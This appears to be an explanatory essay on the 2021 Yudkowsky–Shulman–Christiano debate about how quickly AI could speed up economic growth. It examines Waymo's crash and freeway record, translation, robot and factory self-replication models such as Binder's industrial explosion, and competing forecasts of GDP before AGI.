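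### Driverless cars

Yudkowsky also returned to his example of a fenced city for self-driving cars that handle 99 percent of situations, and complained that nobody had built one. He wrote that many things were possible with current technology, "and yet, they are not done, anywhere on Earth".

If a trip contains a hundred situations and failures are independent, a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations completes only 37 percent of its trips without a failure (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A car that handles 99.99 percent completes 99 percent of them. A fence makes the 99 percent car useful by removing the hardest situations, such as those involving human drivers.

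It is less clear that building such a city would pay. People choose where to live mainly for work, family and the price of housing, and cheap taxis are a weak reason to move. Companies did use the technology where a closed site already existed for other reasons, and have run driverless trucks in mines since about 2008. The cities may be missing partly because they were a bad investment, in which case their absence is little evidence of how often societies waste good ones.

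Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, instead used software to restrict its cars to areas and conditions it had prepared for, where they drove without anyone at the wheel. It opened this service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Shulman wrote that Waymo did not yet seem to have reached humanlike accident rates but was lowering its costs.

By 2026 self-driving technology was clearly safer than human drivers on city streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared the two in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It took the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. According to Smart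 Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities.

Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven little. The overall figure is based on only 64 crashes, so its range of uncertainty from chance alone is roughly 60 to 76 percent. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because no other company publishes its mileage.

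Waymo's own analysis is more favorable and covers more driving. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figure of 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026. In the same article, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software and the cars keep changing, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week.

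Waymo has done much worse on freeways. It began to offer passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, after years of testing, so the insurers' study doesn't cover them. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports the recall that followed. Waymo also stopped freeway trips nationwide and gradually restarted them from late July.

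The same fault returned in the autumn. In early November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. From 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways for both passenger service and testing. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department imposed the ban because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and will keep it until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

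Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It had allowed them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. At half a million rides a week, that is about one for every 260,000 rides, although the rate per freeway trip must have been higher. The recall's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

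The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the fix before it filed the notice. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that federal investigators are investigating cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent this, and a car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January.

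The table separates the delays by cause.

| Period | What passengers waited for | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2020 | Any public driverless service | The cars were not good enough |
| 2020–2024 | Service in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin | Waymo's stepwise testing, and state permits in California |
| 2020–2025 | Freeway trips | Years of testing before Waymo offered them |
| May–July 2026 | Freeway trips | Cars entered construction zones; California restricted them and Waymo paused elsewhere |
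| From November 2026 | Freeway trips | The same fault, still without a fix; California's ban and Waymo's own pause elsewhere |

Most of the delay came from the technology and the company's caution. Even the November ban is a poor example of regulators causing delay, since Waymo stopped in Texas, Arizona and Florida without an order from California's regulator and still has no remedy. If Waymo fixes the fault and the department then takes another year to agree, the regulator will have caused that year of delay. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion from closed courses to phased testing on public roads, which is also the company's own procedure.

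The history partly supports Shulman's point about regulators. They let the cars onto city streets, and the street service has continued through the recalls and federal investigations. But he expected them to judge by accident rates, and California acted on a particular kind of mistake that hurt nobody. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, had argued that summer for judging the cars on data from millions of miles rather than on one viral video. Reimer expects the public to demand that the cars be "magnitudes safer" than people as they spread. A car that beats the average driver may therefore still have to wait for permission, and Shulman's list doesn't account for that wait.

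Five years after the chat, driverless taxis are still too small to show up in GDP, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. If a ride costs $20, half a million rides a week bring in about $520 million a year, or 0.05 percent of the value added of American transportation and warehousing. But ridership has doubled about once a year since August 2024, when Waymo reported 100,000 paid rides a week. At that pace, revenue would take another seven or eight years to reach $100 billion. In this case the haircut looks like a long delay, and nothing so far suggests that the service will stay small permanently.

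### When past trends already include the discount

On the morning of 22 September, in the second part of the transcript, Cotra put Shulman's argument to Yudkowsky again. She asked what he thought of the claim that extending a trend already accounts for the world's stupidity, because that stupidity helped produce the trend.

Some trends already include the effects of delay and mismanagement. Sales of AI chips, for instance, reflect late factories and badly run companies that should have bought more. The evening before, Shulman had predicted that use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get net value from it, and he did not need to lower that prediction to account for mistakes.

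Assuming a normal rate of blunders doesn't support Shulman's GDP claim. The trend in American GDP already includes those blunders, and extending it gives growth of 2 or 3 percent a year, which is Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky noticed this at once and replied that he was the one who expected business as usual. Shulman based his estimate on the size of industries and the tasks that AI could do in them, so it measures potential gains without subtracting losses from blunders. He needed a separate estimate of how much of their potential earlier technologies achieved, and how soon.

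The same problem affects trends far from the final output. A graph of AI test scores reflects the mistakes of AI researchers but not those of hospital administrators, who had no part in producing the scores. Likewise, Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was a poor guide to when a passenger could take a freeway to the airport.

Yudkowsky answered Cotra that trends stop. He said that around 2000 people admired how processor speeds rose every year, and that this version of Moore's Law then ended, although one can redraw the graph with a different measure so that progress seems to continue. A reader replied that Gordon Moore's 1965 graphs never showed processor speed, and that home computers stagnated in the 2010s largely because Intel got stuck on an old manufacturing process, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept improving chips for phones and graphics. If so, the example favors Shulman, because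 one company's mismanagement slowed its own products while the industry kept advancing. This kind of failure affects a trend summed over many competitors much less than it affects the record of a single firm or regulator.

Shulman expected more trends to change the further ahead one looks. The scaling laws for language models had held over eight or nine factors of ten, which made him fairly confident about the next two, but not about ten more. The same caution should apply to the discount for delay and mismanagement. Assuming the usual rate of blunders is reasonable for a somewhat better version of something companies already buy. The past is a weaker guide to AI that replaces whole occupations, because it may provoke opposition that spreadsheets never did, or governments may deliberately restrain it.

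The discount could also shrink. Shulman thought AI's economic impact would speed up as it became better at managing its own introduction and relied less on people to work alongside it. American factories took about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened in 1882 to get large gains from electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. AI that could plan such changes might shorten that delay a great deal. It could do much less about the trials and permits, or about a construction crew's wish for proof that the cars will stop.

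## Robots, factories and chips: uses of AI that speed up production itself

Yudkowsky doubted that economic growth would speed up even if people adopted AI quickly and paid well for it, because the money might go to products that leave the rest of the economy as it was. He raised this on 21 September 2021, after Shulman predicted that sales of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates. Yudkowsky found the prediction fairly plausible, since profitable uses of the chips could "hover around on the economic fringes instead of feeding into core production cycles". His example was "waifutech", meaning AI girlfriends in the style of Japanese cartoons.

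A core production loop, in Yudkowsky's sense, is production whose output goes back into more production. Steel goes into machine tools, machine tools go into factories, and some of those factories make steel. If AI makes one stage cheaper, every later round of production gets cheaper too. An AI girlfriend provides company, which isn't used to produce anything else. He made the same point about video games. AI might improve them a great deal, but that still "doesn't cycle core production loops harder".

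Shulman thought the example was silly. He said large technology companies were already using AI in their web services and internal processes, where regulators did not stand in the way, and that this business was much larger than the market for cartoon companions. Very capable chatbots would work as salespeople and counselors. Hollywood and video games were much bigger than anime, and software and the logistics of Amazon and Walmart were bigger still. He put the potential market at roughly ten times the technology giants of 2021.

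This reply gives the size of industries, but the question was about what kind of industries they are. Hollywood is bigger than anime but does no more to help produce things like steel. Size matters for Shulman's claim about GDP, because a dollar of video games adds as much to this year's total as a dollar of machine tools. The kind of industry affects how fast the economy grows afterward. Logistics and software are large and also help production, since trucks carry steel as well as toys and engineers design machines with software.

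Industries outside the core production loop also contribute to it more than Yudkowsky allowed. Nvidia developed its graphics chips mainly for video games, so gamers paid for hardware that is now central to the loop. In 2012 a team in Toronto used two of Nvidia's gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in AI.

Chips were the part of the loop that Yudkowsky cared about, so he had told Christiano that afternoon that a fourfold rise in computing production would matter to him even if world GDP barely moved.

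### Warehouses and translators

The argument over whether Amazon could ship ten times as much if its warehouses became ten times cheaper depends on how much of a product's price goes to warehouse costs. In 2024 Amazon reported fulfillment costs of $98.5 billion on sales of $638 billion, or about 15 percent. If those costs fell by 90 percent and Amazon passed on all the savings, its prices would fall by about 14 percent. If demand is fairly sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 2, customers would buy about 35 percent more. For shipments to grow tenfold, the elasticity would have to be about 15, which is far too high to be plausible for a general store.

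In October 2025 the New York Times described internal Amazon documents in which the company's robotics team expected to save about 30 cents on each item by 2027. Amazon hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without hiring the 600,000 extra American workers it would otherwise need. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture. Selling twice as many products would be real growth, as Shulman said, but much less than a tenfold increase in shipments.

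Yudkowsky suggested that AI could raise growth through "universal translators that finally work". He had looked for them since OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, but they hadn't come, even though there was a lot of money in industrializing places held back by a language barrier. Shulman estimated that the translation industry was worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and English lessons more. He expected good translation to create hundreds of billions of dollars a year in value, for instance by making it easier to outsource work abroad.

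AI translators did arrive after the dialogue. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation contest, human judges ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, first in nine of eleven language pairs. In 2025 Apple and Google brought live speech translation to earbuds and video calls. Cruder systems had affected trade even before the dialogue. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found in 2019 that a translation system eBay introduced in 2014 had raised exports on the site by 10.9 percent.

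The 10.9 percent figure allows a rough check on Shulman's estimate of "hundreds of billions." World goods exports come to about $24 trillion a year. If half of them cross a language barrier and grow by 10.9 percent, trade rises by $1.3 trillion. Buyers gain only the difference in value between the import and what they would have bought instead. If that is 10 to 20 percent of the price, the gain is $130 to $260 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of world output, which is too little to notice on a chart. Shulman's estimate is therefore about right, or somewhat high. It could be high because large exporters could always hire interpreters, while eBay sellers couldn't.

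Yudkowsky said he would be much more impressed if translation led to more labor mobility, and there is little sign that it has. Frey and Llanos-Paredes found in 2025 that in American regions where people used Google Translate more, employment of translators grew more slowly and fewer job advertisements asked for foreign languages. Those changes save employers money without workers moving. The European Union is a better test, because its citizens may work in any member country and language is one of the main obstacles. Only 3 to 4 percent of working-age EU citizens live in a member country other than their own, a share that has changed little since 2020. Elsewhere, visa rules are a bigger obstacle than language.

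### Factories that build factories

On the afternoon of 21 September, before Shulman joined, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed factories while looking for events that only one of them expected. Christiano said that until the world economy had doubled within a four-year period, he did not expect even prototypes of factories that could build other factories in under two years. He did expect them afterward, and guessed that Tesla and others would try to build them. To Yudkowsky this seemed "so very much after the End Times". He said that if Tesla were excitedly preparing a fully self-duplicating factory, including its mines, chips and solar panels, then the world was clearly behaving as Christiano believed. He noted that this test could prove Christiano's view right but never his own.

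Yudkowsky would not be very surprised by a factory with no people inside that turns refined metal and computer chips into cars, and he expected it to have very little effect on GDP. Such a factory still buys its materials from industries that need people, and the cars it makes don't help build more factories.

Christiano thought mining mattered little. Refined metal is almost none of a factory's cost, so nobody would hurry to automate mining, and Tesla would never own the whole supply chain anyway. Chip plants would automate separately. He expected factories to be fully automated first, and then much of the work of building them. This seems the better way to think about it. An economy can reproduce itself even if every factory in it buys parts from other companies, so there is little reason to wait for a single plant that makes everything, mines included. People could fail to notice when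 automated production became able to reproduce itself, because the process would be spread across thousands of companies.

Christiano also expected robots to halve the human work in manufacturing with only "very modest" gains in GDP. Official figures support this. Manufacturing was 11 percent of American value added in early 2021. If pay is half of that and robots halve the pay, the saving is under 3 percent of GDP, before subtracting the cost of the robots.

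### Shulman's numbers for robots

In the 2021 log Shulman gives no figures for how fast robots could multiply. He supplied them later, for a different situation. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, asked him what would happen in the physical world once AI had already overtaken people at mental work. Yudkowsky had always agreed that an AGI would start its own economy. These figures therefore bear on how fast that economy would grow, and much less on the years before AGI, which the two men had argued about. The argument runs:

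1. Factories make hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and the better ones cost about $50,000. Carmakers produce over 60 million cars a year and take in over $2 trillion.
2. Governments and companies convert car plants to robots, as the United States converted civilian industry in the Second World War. If the plants turn out the same mass of machinery, they can make a billion human-sized robots a year.
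3. In the meantime people supply the hands. Physical motions are perhaps a tenth of paid work, so office workers who switch to manual jobs could multiply manual labor about tenfold, with an AI coaching each of them through a phone and headset.
4. The robot industry grows to ten times the size of today's car industry, about a third of the current economy, and makes 10 billion robots a year. Human muscle stops mattering.
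5. A robot that does a top factory worker's job around the clock produces a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so at $50,000 it pays for itself in months.
6. Speed costs extra. A factory that usually spreads its cost over ten years has to recover most of it in one, which raises capital costs about tenfold. Shulman expected larger scale, better designs and free mental labor to cut costs by tenfold or more and so cancel this out.

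He concluded that the number of robots would double in less than a year, and later in only months. The arithmetic for mass in the second step is correct, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tons each weigh 90 million tons, or 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots.

Mass may be the wrong measure, though. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 cars for a car plant. By floor area, then, the world's car plants could produce some 54 million humanoids a year, about a twentieth of Shulman's billion. Parts are an even tighter limit. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. A billion robots would need 6 billion,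 2,000 times current output. Part of the gap arises because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion, while Shulman assumed management better than any human's. Shulman also overstated the cost of building quickly in his last step, because only the capital part of the cost rises tenfold. If buildings and machines are a fifth of what a robot costs, building quickly makes it 2.8 times as expensive.

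In June 2024 Shulman went through the same reasoning for chips with Wiblin and Harris. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost about $30,000. If it could do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours. TSMC, which makes these chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If TSMC had to earn back the value of that equipment in one year, it would need about 2.4 times the revenue. An H100 at 2.4 times the price would still pay for itself in a month of continuous work.

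### What sets the doubling time

A small formula shows which of these numbers matter. Let v be the value a robot produces in a year after paying for materials and energy, and f the share of it that owners spend on more robots. Let c be the cost of a robot and d the share of robots that wear out each year. Then the stock of robots grows at the rate

g = f·v/c − d

and doubles in ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The table uses invented values, with f at 0.5 and d at 0.15.

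| Yearly output per robot (v) | Doubling time if a robot costs $50,000 | Doubling time if a robot costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| $30,000 | 4.6 years | 1.2 years |
| $15,000 | Never | 3.1 years |

Output per robot, v, falls as the number of robots grows. Owners give the first robots the best-paid jobs, and later ones get what is left. More robots also make more of each product, so its price falls. And each new robot needs tools, floor space and power, which may not grow as fast as the number of robots. Suppose v halves every time the number of robots quadruples. Growth then fades out at 16 times the starting number of robots if each costs $50,000, and at 100 times if each costs $20,000.

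But c can fall as well. If robots make robots, anything that lowers the price of their output lowers their own price too, and if v and c fall together, the growth rate doesn't change. Shulman warned Patel that the return in dollars and the physical rate of copying would "diverge" for this kind of reason. A six-week payback at today's prices shows how much a buyer would want a robot, but not how soon robots could make another set of robots and everything that goes around them.

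Economists call the formula the AK model. Output is a fixed multiple, A, of the capital stock, K, so capital never has diminishing returns. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects to forecasts that start from this model. Its author expects an intelligence explosion and a step change in the pace of progress, but a growth rate orders of magnitude lower than those forecasts predict.

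In ordinary growth models, returns usually diminish because a second machine is worth less when the same worker has to run both. Shulman told Wiblin that AI removes this reason, because investors can then buy workers as well as machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that needs data, with extra data helping less and less. Output in the model still becomes infinite in finite time, because data doesn't wear out and productivity keeps rising with output. Nothing becomes infinite in reality, and the finite time can be long. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power ω, output becomes infinite after 1/(ω·g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. With g at 0.45, that takes 22 years if ω is 0.1 and 222 years if ω is 0.01.

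### How fast a whole economy could copy itself

Robots need trucks, power lines and steel, so a better estimate has to include the whole loop. John von Neumann worked out how in the 1930s. For an economy with a single product, let each dollar of output use up a dollars of materials and δ dollars of worn-out equipment, and let it require b dollars of equipment and buildings to be in place. If everything left over becomes new equipment, the economy grows at

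g = (1 − a − δ) / b

With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.1 for δ and 0.8 for b, growth is 50 percent a year and output doubles in 1.4 years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, did this for about 400 industries at once, using the US government's tables of what each industry bought from the others in 2017. Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumed that AI and robots can do every job and that nobody invents anything else. With many industries, the equation has one highest growth rate, and only one mix of industries can sustain it. That mix is the closest thing to a precise version of Yudkowsky's core production loop. It is heavy on machinery, metals and construction, and it does not depend on whether AI can replace babysitters.

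The fuller write-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts the economy's doubling time at 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and at nine months if they run nonstop. These figures allow for construction delays and for mines that need twice the equipment. If people consume a plausible share of the output, the doubling times rise to 2.2 years and 1.2 years. In the same calculation, a $30,000 robot that replaces about four workers pays for itself in six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double because everything else has to double too, so it is risky to estimate a growth rate from the return on one robot.

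Reaching that point takes longer because today's economy makes many restaurant meals and few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production rose from near zero to tens of millions a year.

The work comes from people close to Shulman's side. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, started the project, and Christiano commented on drafts. However, the tables are public, and the growth rates for other rich countries are similar. The result depends mostly on the assumption of full automation. Binder makes this point when he writes that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, liked the analysis but thought it showed only that such an explosion is possible, and very little about how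 likely it is.

Partial automation matters more to the 2021 dispute than full automation. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because workers freed from the other tasks can move to that one. By the same arithmetic, if people must still do half the tasks, production can only double. The loop speeds up little until the last few tasks are automated, and then a great deal, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Shulman's.

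### Ore, power and chip plants

Ore is the smallest problem in Binder's calculation because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Copper is the main concern among metals. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900, and an economy ten times the size would need roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment per ton. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, though the wiring would be bulkier. Time may matter more than cost. A new mine often takes over a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility study, then more than four years for permits and construction. Binder allows six months for structures, so his figures fit expanding existing mines much better than finding new ones.

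Energy is harder. He estimates that an economy four times today's size would have used up most of the remaining oil, and that switching to solar power and batteries would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

In 2024 Shulman argued that better solar panels could allow energy supply to double in about a month. In a sunny desert, the best thin-film panels return the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. He thought another tenfold improvement was reasonable because the price of panels had fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1 now. Doubling in a month would require putting nearly all the energy into making more panels. If only a quarter went into them, supply would double in 1.9 years with today's panels and in about two months with panels ten times better. His figures also imply that energy use could double only ten or eleven times before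 it had to move into space. That assumes panels could capture 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which carries about 20,000 times as much energy as people now use.

Experts disagree most about chip plants. Wiblin pointed out that a new plant takes years to build. Shulman replied that several makers of complex products had expanded by 30 to 50 percent a year for many years, and that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, limit their expansion because they fear a slump. The other limit is skilled staff, which AI would supply. TSMC had said in 2023 that AI chips brought in 6 percent of its revenue and that this share would reach the teens in five years. Shulman expected a larger share, and it reached the mid-teens in 2024.

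Under Binder's post, one reader argued that cutting-edge chips were plausibly the main bottleneck, if not for the first doubling then by the fourth. Binder replied that these chips are a small part of all the equipment an economy needs, and that companies can make up for long lead times by starting more plants. He admitted that he hadn't studied the matter in detail and that one of his larger sectors could include a chip bottleneck he had missed. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up.

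The number of chips the robots would need is very uncertain. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes a petaflop per second (10^15 operations), or 3.6 × 10^18 operations for an hour of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives a numerical example in which an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations, nearly 300 times as many, and machines take over mental work after about 11 years and physical work after 92. Binder raised his cost estimates for both chips and robots tenfold and found that the economy would still double in just over two years. He conceded that costs a thousand times higher would slow growth considerably, but expected them to fall quickly.

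Shulman often uses biology to show that rapid copying is physically possible. Some cyanobacteria double in a day or less, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. Wiblin objected that large and complicated organisms reproduce much more slowly. Shulman attributed this to food and learning. He said that farm chickens with unlimited feed grow larger than wild adults in six weeks, and that an AI can copy what another has learned, while every child starts from scratch. These are fair points, but flies eat ready-made sugar, whereas a factory has to start with rock. Still, biology need not set the limit. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) questioned whether evolution had found the fastest possible doubling times, since a superintelligence could probably design a more functional robot. Shulman also told Wiblin that his argument would be undermined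 if robots and solar panels were already near the limits of manufacturing, in which case doubling might take a year, or even two or four.

### The robots of 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
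| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robot arms do most of the useful factory work, but their numbers are growing the slowest. The number of humanoids is growing the fastest, but from almost nothing, and Denain and Rivière write that most of them can't do much useful work. Buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide to demand, because people buy them for inspection and security. Unitree, the Chinese company that leads that market, sells one for about $1,600.

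In November 2025 the Californian company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of running time, or a little over one part a minute. Agility Robotics reported the same month that its Digit humanoids had moved 100,000 bins at a warehouse in Georgia, where they had worked since mid-2024. That is about 200 bins a day, which a person could move in an hour or so. A robot working at that pace produces far less than the $60,000 a year in the worked example.

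Amazon is further along with less glamorous machines. It put its millionth warehouse robot to work in July 2025, when it had about 1.5 million employees, and most of those robots carry shelves. In 2025 its engineers also described a robot arm that had placed over 500,000 items on crowded shelves at about human speed. Shulman said in 2021 that robot software was holding these warehouses back, and the improvement since then has been in software. Binder reported in August 2026 that language models could run robot arms and fly drones, and that other systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

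Nobody has yet built the kind of self-duplicating factory that would have changed Yudkowsky's mind. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (November 2026) classes humanoid production as still "direct", meaning that no robot has to take part in making the next one. To match the human population by 2050, the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year, doubling about every 15 months. Tesla said in January 2026 that it would stop making two of its car models in Fremont, California, and build its Optimus robot there instead. That is a small start on the converted car industry Shulman described, but still a long way from a factory that duplicates itself.

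Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if humanoids suddenly became good at most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, and the makers of reducers would also have to expand. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At 3 million a year, with each robot lasting ten years and doing the work of four people, humanoids would eventually replace about 3 percent of the world's workers. Their estimates leave out robots that help build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

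## How long before human-level AI the economic effect would appear

Most estimates of robot production describe an economy in which AI can already do people's jobs. The 2021 conversation was mainly about the years before that, and the participants held three different views of those years.

### Three forecasts

Christiano's forecast is the easiest to check. In *Takeoff Speeds* he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year.

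Yudkowsky expected output to stay on its usual path until shortly before the end of the world, if it ever left that path. He accepted Christiano's test on the condition that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling of output, and he was sure that no four-year doubling would come first. His view allowed for strange and powerful AI a couple of years before the end, since history can be messy, but did not require it.

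Shulman's view differed from both Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's. He thought broadly human-level AGI would bring an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year, but that "tons of economic value is likely to leak out before that". The value would come from systems with worse general intelligence than people but with other advantages, such as far more experience than anyone could gather in a lifetime. On the evening of 21 September, Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would convince him that he lived in the "Eliezerverse", assuming that Shulman expected world GDP to break upward about three years ahead. Shulman replied, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's." Yudkowsky said that calling AI incredibly powerful technology sounded like a belief that AGI was a long way off, and Shulman said it wasn't.

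| | Christiano | Shulman | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turning point | World output doubles within four years | Weaker AI adds a great deal of value, at no stated growth rate | Ordinary growth, which he put at 5 percent a year |
| The turning point | The first year in which output doubles | Broadly human-level AGI | An AI that no longer needs the human economy |
| After it | Ever faster doublings | An intelligence explosion in less than a year | Everyone dies |
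| What would refute it | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it | AGI arrives when AI has earned very little | World growth rises far above normal for years before AGI |

Shulman could be right about the leak even if Christiano is wrong about the doubling. Suppose weaker AI raises annual world output, now about $117 trillion, by $5 trillion over three years. Growth would rise from 3 percent to about 4.4 percent a year, still below the 5 percent that Yudkowsky called normal. Only Shulman's larger claim, that very capable chatbots could more than double GDP, clearly conflicts with Yudkowsky's forecast, and Shulman gave no date for it.

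Christiano's turning point is also the only one defined by output, which depends on factories and power stations. In Binder's calculation, electricity takes about four years to double for the first time even after full automation. World output might therefore take four years to double after AGI arrives, and only later double in a single year. Christiano would then be right by his own test, but nobody would have had a warning before AGI. If output instead doubles in the first year after AGI, he is right only if the four-year doubling starts three or four years before AGI.

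Christiano described one way Yudkowsky's outcome could happen. If AI could fully replace human researchers, and earlier AI had not physically affected the economy, software might improve explosively before output changed at all. He called this view coherent but rather unlikely, because he expected people and AI together to outpace AI alone for some time.

He also guessed that the time an AI would need to set off an explosion without human help might halve every year. On that guess, an AI that needs two years would appear about thirteen years before one that needs two hours, because two years is 8,760 times as long, or about thirteen halvings. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first but disputed that it would clearly come more than two years earlier.

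### Why the effect would grow faster than AI's abilities

Shulman said that AI's economic impact was "increasing superlinearly", meaning that each further gain in ability has a larger economic effect than the last. Early AI needs people to check its work, do the tasks it can't, and introduce it by rewriting software, redesigning jobs and training staff. Later AI needs fewer people for all of this.

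The output formula from the discussion of industries shows the effect. If AI makes the products of a share s of the economy almost free and everything else stays as it was, total output is 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Let s rise by ten percentage points every year:

| Year | s at the end of the year | Output (1 before AI) | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
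| 3 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.67 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 100% |

AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work each year, but growth rises from about 12 percent in the second year to 100 percent in the ninth. This is because ten points is a ninth of the remaining work when AI already does 10 percent of it (s = 0.1), and half of the remaining work when AI does 80 percent (s = 0.8).

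The example also produces Christiano's forecast. Output doubles over the four years in which s goes from 0.2 to 0.6, and doesn't double within a single year until s goes from 0.8 to 0.9. Under this formula, if s rises at a steady pace, a four-year doubling finishes before a one-year doubling starts whenever AI takes at least four years to go from doing none of the work to doing all of it. If AI took three years, a one-year doubling would start before any four-year doubling had finished. In Yudkowsky's picture, s stays near zero, partly because the law keeps weak AI out, and then goes to one almost at once.

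The early figures in the table are much too high as a forecast, because they assume that goods become almost free as soon as AI can make them. The cost of introducing AI should make s rise slowly at first and faster later. If s rises by one point a year, growth is about one percentage point higher than usual, which could be mistaken for an ordinary boom. Shulman's mechanism therefore gives less warning than it may seem to. In the table, output takes five years to double and then grows fivefold in the next four, so GDP would grow most slowly when people had the most time to react.

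### Why part of the gain would go into AI research

His other mechanism reduces the effect on other industries. High pay draws people into AI research, and high bids draw chips there too. A chip can answer an insurance company's calls or run experiments for the next model, and an AI company that expects the next model to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars will outbid the insurer.

Some of this would still appear in GDP. American statisticians have counted research and development as investment since 2013, so GDP includes an AI company's research at cost. But a programmer who leaves an insurer for an AI company adds only the difference in pay to GDP, and the benefit of a better model appears only when someone sells what it produces.

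Pay for AI researchers has risen, as Shulman expected. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Companies are also using AI more in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1 percent or less at the start, so the growth rate makes the change sound larger than it was, but six months is very fast for a company to reallocate its scarcest resource.

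### Why Shulman expected weaker AI to be useful

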